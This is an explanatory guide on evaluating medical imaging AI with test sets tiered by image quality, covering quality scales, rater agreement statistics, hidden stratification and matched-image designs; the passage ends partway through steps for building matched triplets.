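# Testing medical imaging AI on high-, moderate- and low-quality images: how to build the test sets and read the results

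## What a quality-tiered test set is and why one average score is not enough

A quality-tiered test set is a collection of medical images with known diagnoses that testers sort by image quality, usually into high, moderate and low tiers. They run an AI system on the whole collection and report its performance on each tier, as well as the overall figure that an ordinary test gives. The approach suits any system that looks for disease in images, such as retinal photographs, mammograms, prostate MRI scans or video from inside the esophagus.

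A quality-tiered test set is useful because developers and clinics tend to work with different images. In endoscopy, where a doctor passes a camera into the body, *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence* (Jong, Jaspers and colleagues, 2025) reports that virtually all AI systems have been built and tested on images from experts at academic hospitals, although most will be used in community hospitals, where operators have less practice. The difference can be even greater outside hospitals. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, a 2026 field study, describes trained non-specialists photographing mouths on site, where the lighting, the patient's position and the opening of the mouth all vary. Few of the people they photograph have a high-risk lesion, so the patients also differ from those in a typical research collection. Images vary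 with equipment too. *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett's neoplasia* (Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga and colleagues, 2025) notes that endoscopy processors adjust contrast, color and texture according to settings that vary between hospitals, often without the endoscopist's knowledge.

Diagnostic AI often depends on good images more heavily than human readers do, according to *Prostate MRI quality improvement* (2026), a roadmap from a European working group of radiologists, which also describes the influence of image quality on AI as "insufficiently studied". *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* (2025) reports that software for finding aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain) on CT scans performed inconsistently when image quality was suboptimal, and handled changes in quality less well than radiologists did. The comparison with radiologists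 is loose, since they graded the images by eye while the software searched for aneurysms. The paper's more useful finding for testers is that the software's responses did not follow the usual relationship between radiation dose, image quality and diagnostic performance. If this holds more widely, testers can't tell by looking at an image how well an AI system will do on it, so they need to measure the system's performance at each level of quality.

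### The terms

Acquisition quality is how well the operator and equipment captured an image, regardless of what disease it shows. For example, a sharp photograph of a badly diseased retina has high acquisition quality. A quality tier is a group of test images with similar acquisition quality. In an endoscopy test set, clean, well-lit frames might go into the high tier and frames with mucus over the lens into the low tier.

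It is not obvious where to draw the lines between quality tiers. Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) note in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that there is still no consensus on what makes an image good. Researchers measure quality by how well readers perform a diagnostic task with the image, by readers' ratings, or by a computed number such as the signal-to-noise ratio, and these measures can disagree. In one comparison the paper cites, readers rated low-dose CT scans with AI reconstruction slightly higher than standard scans (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5), but found only 136 of 161 liver metastases on them, against 159 on the standard scans.

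To score a system, testers need to know which patients have the disease. The reference standard is the best available evidence of this. For the Barrett's system, which looks for early cancer in people whose esophagus lining has changed in a way that raises their cancer risk, Jong and colleagues used laboratory examination of tissue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses only the term "agreement" for the result of a comparison with anything less than a reference standard, because two tests can agree and both be wrong (*Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, 2007). This matters especially for low tiers because an expert who judges from the same blurred picture as the AI is a weak check on it.

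Most of these systems give each image a score and call the image positive if the score is above a set value, the operating threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an image that scores 0.62 counts as suspected disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system calls positive. If it flags 85 of 100 cancer patients, its sensitivity is 85%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it calls negative. If it clears 150 of 200 healthy people, its specificity is 75%. As the threshold drops, sensitivity rises or stays the same, and specificity falls or stays the same.

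AUC, the area under the ROC curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.80 means that the diseased case scores higher in four out of five such pairs; guessing would give 0.50. AUC can therefore show whether a system still distinguishes diseased cases from healthy ones in poor images, but it does not measure how many cancers a clinic will miss at its chosen threshold.

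A threshold set on one manufacturer's images can give very different results on another's. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, a 2025 study, covers three AI systems and images from two manufacturers, Philips and GE. When the researchers set the threshold on Philips images and applied it to GE images, the cancer detection rate fell by 13% to 33%, depending on the system, and the false-positive rate fell by 39% to 78%. When they set it on GE images and applied it to Philips images, the detection rate rose by 11% to 33%, while the false-positive rate rose by 63% for one system and more than 430% for the other two. The women screened at the different sites were similar in age, breast density and rate of cancer, so the researchers do not think patient differences were the main cause.

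This is one form of domain gap, the loss of performance when images in use differ from those used in training. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* (2026), a review of AI that reads cervical smears, gives an extreme example. A vendor had claimed a specificity of at least 63.5%, and an independent validation found 12%. The researchers who reported the drop blamed it partly on differences in slide preparation, scanner and staining. Because many things changed at once, it is hard to tell afterwards how much each contributed. A quality-tiered test set is meant to measure the effect of one contributor, acquisition quality, on its own.

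### How an average hides a weak tier

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients with cancer. For 900 of them the image is of high quality, and the system detects 95%. For the other 100 the image is of low quality, and it detects 55%. Then

overall sensitivity = (900 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.55) ÷ 1,000 = (855 + 55) ÷ 1,000 = 91%.

A hospital that sees only the overall sensitivity of 91% will expect the system to miss about one cancer in eleven, but for a patient with a poor image the chance of a miss is 45%. The system misses 45 cancers in the high tier and 45 in the low tier, so a tenth of the patients account for half of the missed cancers. Even if the system missed every cancer in the low tier, its overall sensitivity would be 85.5%, which many readers would consider decent.

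The average behaves this way because it weights each tier by its share of the diseased cases. Those weights are a property of the test set, not of the system. At a clinic where half of the cancer patients had low-quality images, the same system with the same sensitivity in each tier would detect 75% of cancers.

Specificity averages the same way, weighted by the number of healthy cases in each tier, but AUC does not, because a pooled AUC also counts pairs in which the diseased image comes from one tier and the healthy image from another. If poor images lower all of a system's scores, a diseased case in the low-quality tier may score below a healthy case in the high-quality tier, and the pooled AUC can then be worse than the AUC in either tier. A single AUC for a mixed test set can therefore be misleadingly high or low.

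### Hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named the general problem hidden stratification. The data contain unlabeled subsets, and the system may do badly on one of them while the larger subsets dominate the overall score and mask the failure. In a set of pelvic X-rays, a system found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, another system had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a visible chest drain and 0.77 for cases without. A chest drain is the treatment, so the system did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The overall AUC still looked respectable because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had a drain.

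Those subsets differ in disease and treatment. Later work suggests that the way an image was made can matter at least as much. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a system that detects an enlarged heart on about 22,000 chest X-rays. Its overall sensitivity was 47%. Sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded attributes such as sex, age and race, and from 10% to 98% across 15 groups that a clustering algorithm found. In the group with 98% sensitivity, specificity was only 2% because the system called nearly every image positive. The algorithm also used the system's predictions to form the groups, which must account for some of the spread. But AUC also varied, from 0.67 to 0.89. Acquisition factors had the strongest association with the groups, but these were mostly the view and the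 direction of the X-ray beam, which are different from blur or noise.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped chest X-rays by the balance between coarse structure and fine detail in the image signal, which reflects aspects of image quality such as sharpness and sensor noise. AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and proportion of disease, in some cases nearly twice as much. Clinical records don't contain this information, so breaking results down by age, sex or hospital would miss it. Halimi and colleagues also could not readily explain the differences by what was visible in the images, so tiers assigned by eye may miss them too.

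In *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) recommend that subsets like these be "specifically delineated within test datasets". Each subset should be large enough for meaningful statistics, and testers should record why and how they collected it. The committee behind the recommendations advises choosing subsets during planning, before anyone gathers data. This order matters because missing details about an image are hard or impossible to recover later, and a tester who picks subsets after seeing the results can find one with poor results by chance or leave out one with inconvenient results. The committee wrote for pathology, where the images show tissue under a microscope, but thinks much of the advice also applies to radiology and ophthalmology.

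Quality tiers apply this advice to acquisition quality and share its main weakness. As Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had already pointed out, labeling subsets in advance protects only against the failures that somebody thought of. For example, a system can pass in all three tiers and still fail on subtle fractures.

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain performance across important subgroups, including geographic sites and data collection equipment, at each operating threshold where applicable, but it does not list image quality among them. The draft was still not final in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made finishing it a priority for the coming year. According to *meval* (2025), a paper on software for subgroup analysis, much of the literature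 on evaluation deals with aggregate performance and offers little guidance on breaking results down properly.

### Three ways to fill the tiers

Matched triplets are sets of three images of the same patient and site, one for each tier, and they show whether quality alone changes the system's output. Routine-image tiers are images from ordinary care sorted by quality, and they show how the system performs on the poor images a clinic produces. Synthetic degradation uses a computer to add blur, noise or other damage to clean images, and it shows which kind of damage worsens the system's performance.

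Results from different test set designs are not interchangeable. Patients whose routine images come out badly may also be harder to diagnose, so a low score on the low-quality tier of routine images can reflect the patients as well as the image quality. Matched triplets remove that difference but rely on images that somebody chose for the purpose. Synthetic degradation gives testers the most control but is the least realistic. Homeyer and colleagues advise against using any synthetic images in test sets, because the techniques that produce them rely on simplified models of how real images vary. That advice seems right for estimating a system's performance in a clinic, but it is less convincing for finding out whether blur does more harm than noise, since the tester then needs to change one thing at a time.

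## Defining the quality tiers and labelling the images

Before sorting images into tiers, testers have to define quality, choose which causes of poor images to include, and set the boundaries between tiers. Raters or software then apply those decisions to every image. Mistakes at this stage can hide a real weakness in the AI or make one appear where there is none.

### What quality means

The easiest definition to automate is how closely an image matches a clean version of itself. A common measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), starts with the mean square error (MSE). Software subtracts each pixel's value from that of the matching pixel in the clean image, squares the difference and averages the squares over the whole image. Then

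PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² ÷ MSE),

where MAX is the highest pixel value, often 255. The result is in decibels, and a higher number means a closer match.

Averaging over the whole image can hide the loss of a small lesion. Suppose a retinal photograph measures 1,000 × 1,000 pixels and shows one lesion of 30 × 30 pixels that is 50 gray levels darker than its surroundings. If damage erases only the lesion, 900 pixels in a million change by 50 levels, so the MSE is 2.25 and the PSNR is 44.6 decibels. If instead the whole photograph is 10 levels too dark, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 decibels, although the lesion is about as easy to see as before. The photograph that has lost its lesion therefore has a much higher PSNR than the one that still shows it.

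The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares an image with the clean version on brightness, contrast and structure, then multiplies the three results. It comes closer to human judgment than the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of work on photographs of the retina, shows how quality measures respond to four kinds of damage. PSNR reacted to darkening and to a slight shift of the picture but hardly to blur or spots. SSIM registered blur but was still not sensitive enough to small local changes. Measures that need no clean image, such as BRISQUE and NIQE, detected blur well but darkening and spots poorly, partly because they were designed for everyday photographs. *Deep learning reconstruction of accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen's thesis on faster prostate scans, likewise reports that in practice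 whole-image measures can mask damage in the regions that matter for diagnosis.

PSNR and SSIM also need a clean version of each image for comparison, which ordinary clinical images lack. They are most useful when testers have degraded a clean image by computer and kept the original.

A second definition is based on whether a reader can see the anatomy that the task requires. Most clinical quality scales work this way, and it suits tiers because raters can apply it to any image. However, an image's tier then depends on the task. In *Evaluation of Retinal Image Quality Assessment Networks in Different Color-spaces*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2019) created EyeQ, a set of 28,792 retinal photographs with quality labels. They wanted images good enough to diagnose eye disease in general, so they rejected some photographs that showed damage from diabetes but not the parts of the eye needed to check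 for glaucoma. If researchers use these labels to test an AI system for diabetic eye disease alone, the lowest tier will include some images that are readable for that task, and the system may look more robust than it is.

A third definition ties quality to how well a person or system makes the diagnosis. Coelho and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands did this for prostate MRI in an August 2026 *Radiology* study, according to AuntMinnie's *AI framework could improve MRI quality control in prostate cancer*. They trained a model on 1,229 T2-weighted series, which best show the prostate's anatomy. The model learned from expert readers' quality labels and gives a continuous score from 0 (poor) to 1 (excellent), as Grand Challenge's *Deep Learning Image Quality for Prostate MRI* (2025) describes. The team then scored 568 other exams from the same hospital. As they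 raised the quality threshold, the AUC of a cancer-detecting AI rose from 0.92 to 0.99, and radiologists' accuracy rose from 77% to 85%.

Unlike labels such as "good" or "usable", a threshold on this score corresponds to a measured level of diagnostic performance. But the study covers one hospital and one type of MRI sequence, and the same score may correspond to a different level of performance elsewhere. Results across rising thresholds also do not show the AI's AUC on the poor images alone, which a tester would report for a low tier. Patients with clear scans may also have been easier to diagnose for reasons other than image quality.

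Other evidence on prostate MRI suggests that expert-rated quality can have little to do with diagnostic performance. In *Real-world Inter-rater Agreement of PI-QUAL Version 2* (van den Kroonenberg, Barentsz and colleagues, 2026), radiologists graded scans on PI-QUAL, the main quality scale for this exam. Among 258 men with biopsy results, the radiologists' AUC for cancer was 0.65 on scans of inadequate quality and 0.60 on the rest. This is weak evidence that quality makes no difference, because the inadequate group had only 62 men, and men with no suspicious finding on either MRI or ultrasound had no biopsy. The radiologists did give an indeterminate cancer score more often when quality was inadequate (19% of readings against 13%). A prospective study, *Impact of prostate mpMRI quality on diagnostic accuracy in prostate cancer* (Cannoletta, Brembilla and colleagues, 2026), supported quality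 control based on PI-QUAL.

The second definition is the best choice for most test sets. Raters judge what they can see, and the test then measures the effect on diagnosis. If the definition already includes that effect, the test can become circular.

### When the AI defines its own tiers

The circularity is worst when the AI under test also decides which images count as poor. Suppose a system examines 100 equally sharp images of cancer and misses 20. A tester without quality labels calls the 30 images with the lowest system scores "low quality". All 20 misses fall into that group, because a miss is by definition a score below the operating threshold. Sensitivity is therefore 10 out of 30, or 33%, in the "low" tier and 100% in the other. The results appear to show that the system performs much worse on poor images, even though the set contains no poor images.

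Choosing cut-offs by performance has a milder form of the same problem. If a tester tries many cut-offs on a quality score and reports the one at which the AI's AUC drops most, some of that drop will be chance. Coelho and colleagues avoided the worst form of the problem because their quality score came from experts' labels, not from the cancer AI's mistakes. A tester who wants cut-offs with a diagnostic meaning can set them using a different AI system or human readers, on different patients, and fix them before running the system under test. Even then, two AI systems trained on similar data may fail on the same images for reasons unrelated to quality.

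### Which causes to include

The operator, the equipment or the patient can cause poor images. In retinal photography, Li and colleagues list uneven light, spots from dust or eyelashes, haze from a cataract (a clouded lens), and blur when the patient cannot hold their gaze. For prostate MRI, *PI-QUAL version 2* (de Rooij, Allen and colleagues, 2024) lists movement, gas in the rectum, metal hip implants, weak signal in patients with large hips, the scanner's strength and software, and staff training.

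All of these are worth including because they will occur in the images a clinic's AI receives. But patients whose condition degrades the image also differ from other patients in ways that may affect the AI. People with cataracts or hip implants, for example, tend to be older. Sometimes the disease itself spoils the image, as when bleeding from advanced diabetic eye disease clouds the view of the retina. Advanced disease is more common among EyeQ's rejected images than among its good ones.

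Testers can deal with this by assigning the tier from the image alone and recording the cause of any quality problem in a separate field. De Rooij and colleagues recommend something similar for clinical reports, where the radiologist would score each part of the exam and describe what limited it. Testers can then check whether poor AI results on the low tier persist when they exclude patients with cataracts. They can also see which failures a clinic could prevent by retaking a blurred photograph, which wouldn't help if a cataract were the cause.

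Different causes of poor image quality can also produce opposite errors. In the Barrett's work, blur and a collapsed esophagus mainly led the AI to miss cancers, while mucus and bubbles mainly led to false alarms. A low-quality tier that mixes these images may show a moderate loss of both sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't match the AI's performance on either kind.

Testers should record the device used for each image and try to include every device in every tier. If nearly all the low-tier images come from one old scanner, comparing the tiers means comparing scanners as much as image quality, and the AI may be reacting to that scanner's color or contrast.

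### How many tiers, and where to cut

Fu and colleagues used three grades instead of two to allow for photographs that are slightly blurred but that an ophthalmologist can still read. They argued that such images should be neither rejected nor accepted, because they may mislead an automated system. Gong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Acquire Precise and Comparable Fundus Image Quality Score*, point out that even with three grades, images of visibly different quality end up in the same grade, and they gave each of their 2,246 retinal photographs a score from 0 to 100 as well as one of three labels. But each extra tier leaves fewer cases per tier, and raters find it harder to agree on fine distinctions. A reasonable compromise is to have raters use a finer scale, then combine its levels into three tiers using cut-offs chosen beforehand.

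Four existing scales show how differently people have drawn the lines. Each is set out here with its highest level first.

| Scale | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeQ, retinal photographs | Good: no low-quality factors, and all signs of retinal disease clearly visible | Usable: slight flaws, but ophthalmologists can identify the main structures and lesions; with uneven light, more than 80% of the image is readable | Reject: too poor for a full and reliable diagnosis even by ophthalmologists, or the optic disc or macula is invisible |
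| FundaQ-8, retinal photographs | Score of 0.8 or more | Score between 0.4 and 0.8 | Score below 0.4 |
| PI-QUAL v2, prostate MRI without contrast dye | 3 (optimal): both sequences score 4 out of 4 | 2 (acceptable): both score at least 3, but not both 4 | 1 (inadequate): either scores 2 or less |
| Cleaning scale, Barrett's endoscopy | Optimal: mucus, bubbles or other material cover less than 5% of the surface | Satisfactory: they cover 5% to 50% | Inadequate: they cover more than 50% |

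EyeQ's raters consider four kinds of flaw (blur, uneven light, low contrast and artifacts) and make one overall judgment of each image. They fail any image that is missing either the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, or the macula, the area of sharpest vision.

*FundaQ-8* (Lee, Asnir and colleagues, 2025) replaces the overall judgment with eight items: sharpness, field of view, color, artifacts, blood vessels, macula, optic disc and optic cup (the hollow in the center of the disc). Each gets 0, 1 or 2 points, and the score is the total divided by 16. Raters know exactly what to look at, but high points on some items can make up for low points on others. One of the paper's examples gets 0 for color, 0 for the macula and full points for everything else, so it scores 12 out of 16, or 0.75, and falls in the middle tier. With full points for color, it would score 0.875 and count as high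 quality despite the 0 for the macula, whereas EyeQ's scale rejects images in which the macula isn't visible.

The evidence for FundaQ-8's cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.8 is also weak. The paper's table lists an AI's accuracy as 55% in the lowest tier and 48% in the middle tier, but the text gives 63% for the middle tier. Because these results conflict, it is unclear whether the AI's performance changes at the cut-offs.

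PI-QUAL v2 first sets requirements for how the technologist sets up the scan. The T2-weighted images need slices 3 mm thick. The diffusion-weighted images, which show how freely water moves through tissue, need slices of at most 4 mm. They must also include an image at a high diffusion setting (a b-value of at least 1,400) and a map calculated from at least two lower settings. A sequence that fails a requirement gets no points. The radiologist then scores each sequence on four criteria, which cover whether structures such as the prostate capsule are clear and whether artifacts spoil the image.

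Images taken with contrast dye have their own technical requirements (3 mm slices, a new image at least every 15 seconds, and suppression of the signal from fat) and two quality criteria. Contrast images that meet both criteria raise a scan's score from 1 to 2 if one of the other sequences has full marks, and those that fall short lower a score of 3 to 2. De Rooij and colleagues advise against adding up the points, so a perfect T2-weighted sequence cannot by itself make up for a bad diffusion-weighted one. Their approach is closer to what a tester needs than FundaQ-8's total, because an AI that depends on both sequences may fail when either is bad.

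The Barrett's cleaning scale comes from Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2025), *The development and ex vivo evaluation of a computer-aided quality control system*. They based it loosely on GRACE, a published cleanliness scale for endoscopy of the stomach and esophagus. They also rate clarity, from 1 (hardly any identifiable lining) to 5 (a perfectly clear view), and record whether the esophagus is open or collapsed. To pass their quality filter, an image must score above 3 for clarity, show an open esophagus and be clean enough. A tester could extend this rule to three tiers by placing each image in the tier of its worst rating. Cut-offs such as 5% and 50% are useful because two people can check them against the same picture. But Jong and colleagues note that nobody has validated their quality criteria clinically.

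Labels from different scales, or even from two versions of one scale, are not interchangeable. Lee, Caglic and colleagues (2024), in *PI-QUAL version 2 image quality categorisation and inter-reader agreement*, graded the same 350 prostate scans with the old and new versions of PI-QUAL. They placed 65% of the scans in the top category with the old version, reduced to three levels, compared with 9% with the new one. When they ignored the contrast images, the share of scans graded inadequate on the new version rose from 36% to 70%. A clinic therefore learns very little from a test report that uses the label "high quality" without naming the scale and version.

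Testers also need to decide whether the low tier should include images too poor to read. De Rooij and colleagues say that a radiologist should not give a cancer score to a scan of inadequate quality, and EyeQ's lowest grade is for images that even ophthalmologists cannot use reliably. A tester who uses these grades as the low tier is measuring the AI's performance on images that a doctor would refuse to read. For a clinic that repeats such images anyway, a low tier of poor but readable images is more informative, with ungradable images counted separately.

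### Labeling the images

Good labeling starts with written criteria and example images, because words like "adequate" mean different things to different people. In *Deep learning for quality assessment of axial T2-weighted prostate MRI* (Gloe, Borisch and colleagues, 2025), four radiologists used a scale from 0 (uninterpretable) to 3 (more than adequate for diagnosis). They first graded 16 scans together, four for each level, and kept these as references. Gong and colleagues gave their raters a reference set of 330 retinal photographs that an experienced ophthalmologist had already scored.

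At least two people should then rate each image independently. Jong and colleagues used one rater per image for the data that trained their quality software and two for the test images. This is a sensible way to divide limited time, because errors in test labels directly affect the results, whereas those in training data may partly cancel out.

Raters should not know the diagnosis or the AI's output. A rater who knows that the AI missed a cancer may decide on a second look that the image is slightly blurred. A few such decisions move misses from the high tier to the low one, making the AI appear more sensitive to image quality than it is. Gloe and colleagues withheld clinical information from their raters, as did Lee, Caglic and colleagues. But in the study by van den Kroonenberg and colleagues, the radiologists saw each man's level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, and also scored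 the scans for cancer. Blinding can never be complete, because a large tumor is visible in the image.

Studies differ in how they settle the label when raters disagree. Van den Kroonenberg and colleagues took the majority score and called in a fifth radiologist when there was no majority. Gloe and colleagues took the median, with one radiologist as arbitrator. For EyeQ, Fu and colleagues discarded the images whose labels were ambiguous. That is defensible for training software but bad for a test set. The discarded images are likely to be the borderline ones, which a clinic can't discard, and removing them makes the tiers look more distinct than they are in practice.

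Raters should score the images independently before any discussion, because agreement measured afterwards means little. Gong and colleagues report that the six raters' scores had a standard deviation below 4.34 points out of 100 for half of their photographs. But the raters had discussed and adjusted scores that differed greatly, so the figure probably overstates their initial agreement.

### Measuring agreement

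The share of images on which two raters agree is easy to understand, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table below shows two imaginary sets of 100 images that raters A and B sort into "adequate" and "low".

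| | Both say adequate | Both say low | Only A says low | Only B says low | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mostly adequate | 75 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.22 | 0.73 |

In the first set, each rater calls half of the images low, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the second set, each rater calls 15% of the images low. Chance agreement rises to 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and kappa drops to (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.22, although the raters still agree on 80 images.

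Gwet's AC1, in the last column, estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. With two categories, the estimate is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of images that the raters call low. This is 0.255 in the second set, which gives an AC1 of 0.73. Many researchers prefer AC1 when one category dominates, because kappa can then be low despite good raw agreement. But the low kappa in the second set is also useful, because it reflects the raters' disagreement about which images are low. B agrees with only 5 of A's 15 low labels, so a low tier built from either rater's labels would be unreliable.

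Lee, Caglic and colleagues found this effect in real data. Their two radiologists agreed on the quality of the contrast images in 80% of scans, but kappa was only 0.26. A version of kappa adjusted for the imbalance was 0.61.

On ordered scales researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement of one step as less serious than one of three. For the T2-weighted images on the five-level scale, the same two radiologists gave identical scores in 45% of scans, and weighted kappa was 0.66. When the researchers reduced the scale to two levels, agreement rose to 75% but kappa fell to 0.49. Because these figures depend on the method chosen, testers should publish the full table of counts so that readers can calculate any of them.

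In Jong and colleagues' study of Barrett's endoscopy, two raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.72 for the five-point clarity scale and 0.93 for cleaning, and a kappa of 0.83 for whether the esophagus was open. The researchers suggest that agreement was lowest for clarity because that scale had more levels and no standard criteria, while the cleaning scale was based on a published framework. None of the 51 patients in this comparison had early cancer, so it did not test whether raters agree as well when a tumor is in view.

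### Why studies of PI-QUAL v2 disagree

Studies of the new PI-QUAL have reached opposite conclusions about whether radiologists can apply it consistently. In *Multicenter analysis for inter reader agreement of PIQUAL score v2* (Orman, Sirolu and colleagues, 2025), five radiologists with basic experience graded scans of 274 men from five centers, and every pair agreed almost perfectly. In the study by Van den Kroonenberg and colleagues, four experts graded 352 scans, also from five centers, and agreed barely better than chance. The studies use different agreement coefficients, so it helps to compare their results for the full three-level scale side by side.

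| Study | Raters | Agreement | Weighted kappa | Weighted AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Caglic and colleagues | 2 experts | 61% (exact) | 0.54 | not given |
| Orman and colleagues | 5 with basic experience | not given | not given | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| van den Kroonenberg and colleagues, all raters | 4 experts | 67% (weighted) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| The same, without one strict rater | 3 experts | 74% (weighted) | 0.15 | 0.24 |

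The choice of coefficient does not explain the main conflict, because the 2025 and 2026 studies both report weighted AC1, with values of 0.82 and 0.04. It does obscure a second conflict. With the strict rater excluded and the scale reduced to two levels, van den Kroonenberg and colleagues obtain an AC1 of 0.51. They call this moderate and consider it more in line with earlier work, including the kappa of 0.54 from Lee, Caglic and colleagues. But kappa for those same two-level ratings is 0.18, so when both studies are compared on kappa, the experts in the 2026 study still agreed much less than the earlier pair.

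Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how the raters used the scale. The strict rater followed the written rule that a scan with the wrong technical settings fails, and classed 83% of scans as inadequate. The others, who included members of the group that developed PI-QUAL, overrode the rule when the images looked readable, and classed 12% to 43% as inadequate. According to van den Kroonenberg and colleagues, the raters in the 2026 study had no joint training, whereas those in the 2025 study had held a consensus meeting beforehand. The mix of scans may also have contributed, since AC1 tends to be high when most scans fall into one category.

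Training seems to help raters agree. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving prostate MRI quality assessment across diverse evaluators and institutional practice*, gave ten radiologists and technologists a 90-minute lecture on PI-QUAL v2. Their agreement on whether scans were adequate, measured by AC1, rose from 0.21 to 0.47. The study used only 15 scans, and participants judged them by personal experience before the lecture and by PI-QUAL after it, so the gain may come from having a written scale as much as from the teaching. After the lecture, they still agreed no better than chance on one item, the level of noise in the diffusion-weighted images.

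Testers can settle the argument over technical settings by deciding in advance whether a wrong setting lowers an image's tier. Software can then read slice thickness and similar settings from the image file, so the raters need to judge only what they see.

### Automated quality labels

Software can label thousands of images with little effort and gives the same image the same label every time. Its labels can match people's labels almost as closely as people's labels match each other. In the Barrett's study, agreement between software and people was 0.73 for clarity, 0.91 for cleaning and 0.89 for an open esophagus. The prostate model from Gloe and colleagues had a kappa of 0.66 with the radiologists' scores, compared with 0.69 to 0.79 between pairs of radiologists.

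But good overall agreement can hide poor performance in the tier that matters most. Gloe and colleagues' model did worst on uninterpretable scans, which made up only 8% of the data even though the team had deliberately looked for poor scans. On an accuracy measure that adjusts for category size, it scored 0.25 for these scans and 0.59 for the best ones. Software like this might sort good images from mediocre ones well enough but still need a person to check its low tier.

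Software may also mistake disease for poor quality. Nakai and colleagues examined this in a three-center prostate MRI study, summarized in EMJ's *Assessing Bias in Prostate Cancer Detection*. They trained a model on 1,719 image series that radiologists had graded for quality, and applied it to 11,723 exams of men with no known prostate cancer at the time. They compared men whose scans the model classified as degraded with men whose scans were classified as optimal, matched for age, PSA level and other factors. Significant cancer was detected in 26.3% of men with moderately degraded scans and 22.7% of their matches. For mildly degraded scans, the figures were 22.9% and 20.2%.

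The model may have scored some of the changes that cancer causes as degradation. Or men whose scans come out badly may have a higher risk for reasons that the matching missed. Since the model learned from radiologists' grades, the bias might also have come from those grades, in which case human labels would not remove it. The differences are small, about three percentage points. But if certain tumors make a scan look degraded, the lower tiers will contain more of them, and the AI's sensitivity there will partly reflect the type of tumor. Testers who use automated labels can have blinded raters grade a sample of diseased and healthy cases, then check whether the software rates the diseased ones lower than the raters do.

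### What mislabeling does to the results

Random labeling errors make the tiers look more alike. Suppose an AI detects 90% of cancers in truly high-quality images and 60% in truly low-quality ones, and that the two tiers are the same size. If a fifth of each tier carries the other tier's label, the measured sensitivities are

labeled high: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

labeled low: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%.

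If a share m of each tier is mislabeled, the measured gap is the true gap times (1 − 2m). With 20% mislabeled, a true gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to 18. At 50%, the labels are worthless and the measured gap is zero.

Under simple assumptions, kappa can be used to estimate how much mislabelling shrinks the measured gap between tiers. If the two tiers are equal in size and two raters each mislabel a share m of the images, independently of each other, kappa is (1 − 2m)². The gap measured with one rater's labels is then the true gap multiplied by the square root of kappa. A kappa of 0.36 corresponds to the example above, with 60% of the gap left, and a kappa of 0.64 would leave 80%. If the raters tend to make the same mistakes, kappa will be higher and the estimate too optimistic.

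When the tiers differ in size, labeling errors distort the smaller tier's results more. If a test set has 900 cancers in high-quality images and 100 in low-quality images, with true sensitivities of about 90% and 60%, mislabeling 5% of each group leaves the low tier with 95 images that belong there and 45 that don't. Its measured sensitivity is then 70% instead of 60%, while the high tier's barely changes. When poor images are rare, it therefore helps to have extra raters recheck every image in the low tier.

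In practice, raters tend to confuse images near the cut-off, where the AI's performance is probably between the two tiers' averages. Mislabelling may therefore shrink the measured gap between tiers less than these calculations suggest. Errors that are not random can widen the gap. For example, a rater who has seen the AI's output might move the cases it missed into the low tier. A small gap is reassuring only if the raters worked blind and agreed well.

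## Using matched images of the same patient at each quality level

With matched triplets, a tester runs the AI on high-, moderate- and low-quality images of the same lesion. If the AI misses the lesion only in the lower-quality images, differences between patients can't be the reason. A research group in Amsterdam and Eindhoven used this design in both of its 2025 studies of Barrett's esophagus.

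### How to build the triplets

1. Enroll patients whose images the developers did not use for training. The separation has to be by patient, because a new frame of a training patient may show a lesion that the system has already learned.
2. Record video of each examination, and examine tissue to establish whether the patient has the disease.
3. Pick a position in the organ and choose one high-, one moderate- and one low-quality frame that show it.
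4. Have a second, more experienced person check the choice.
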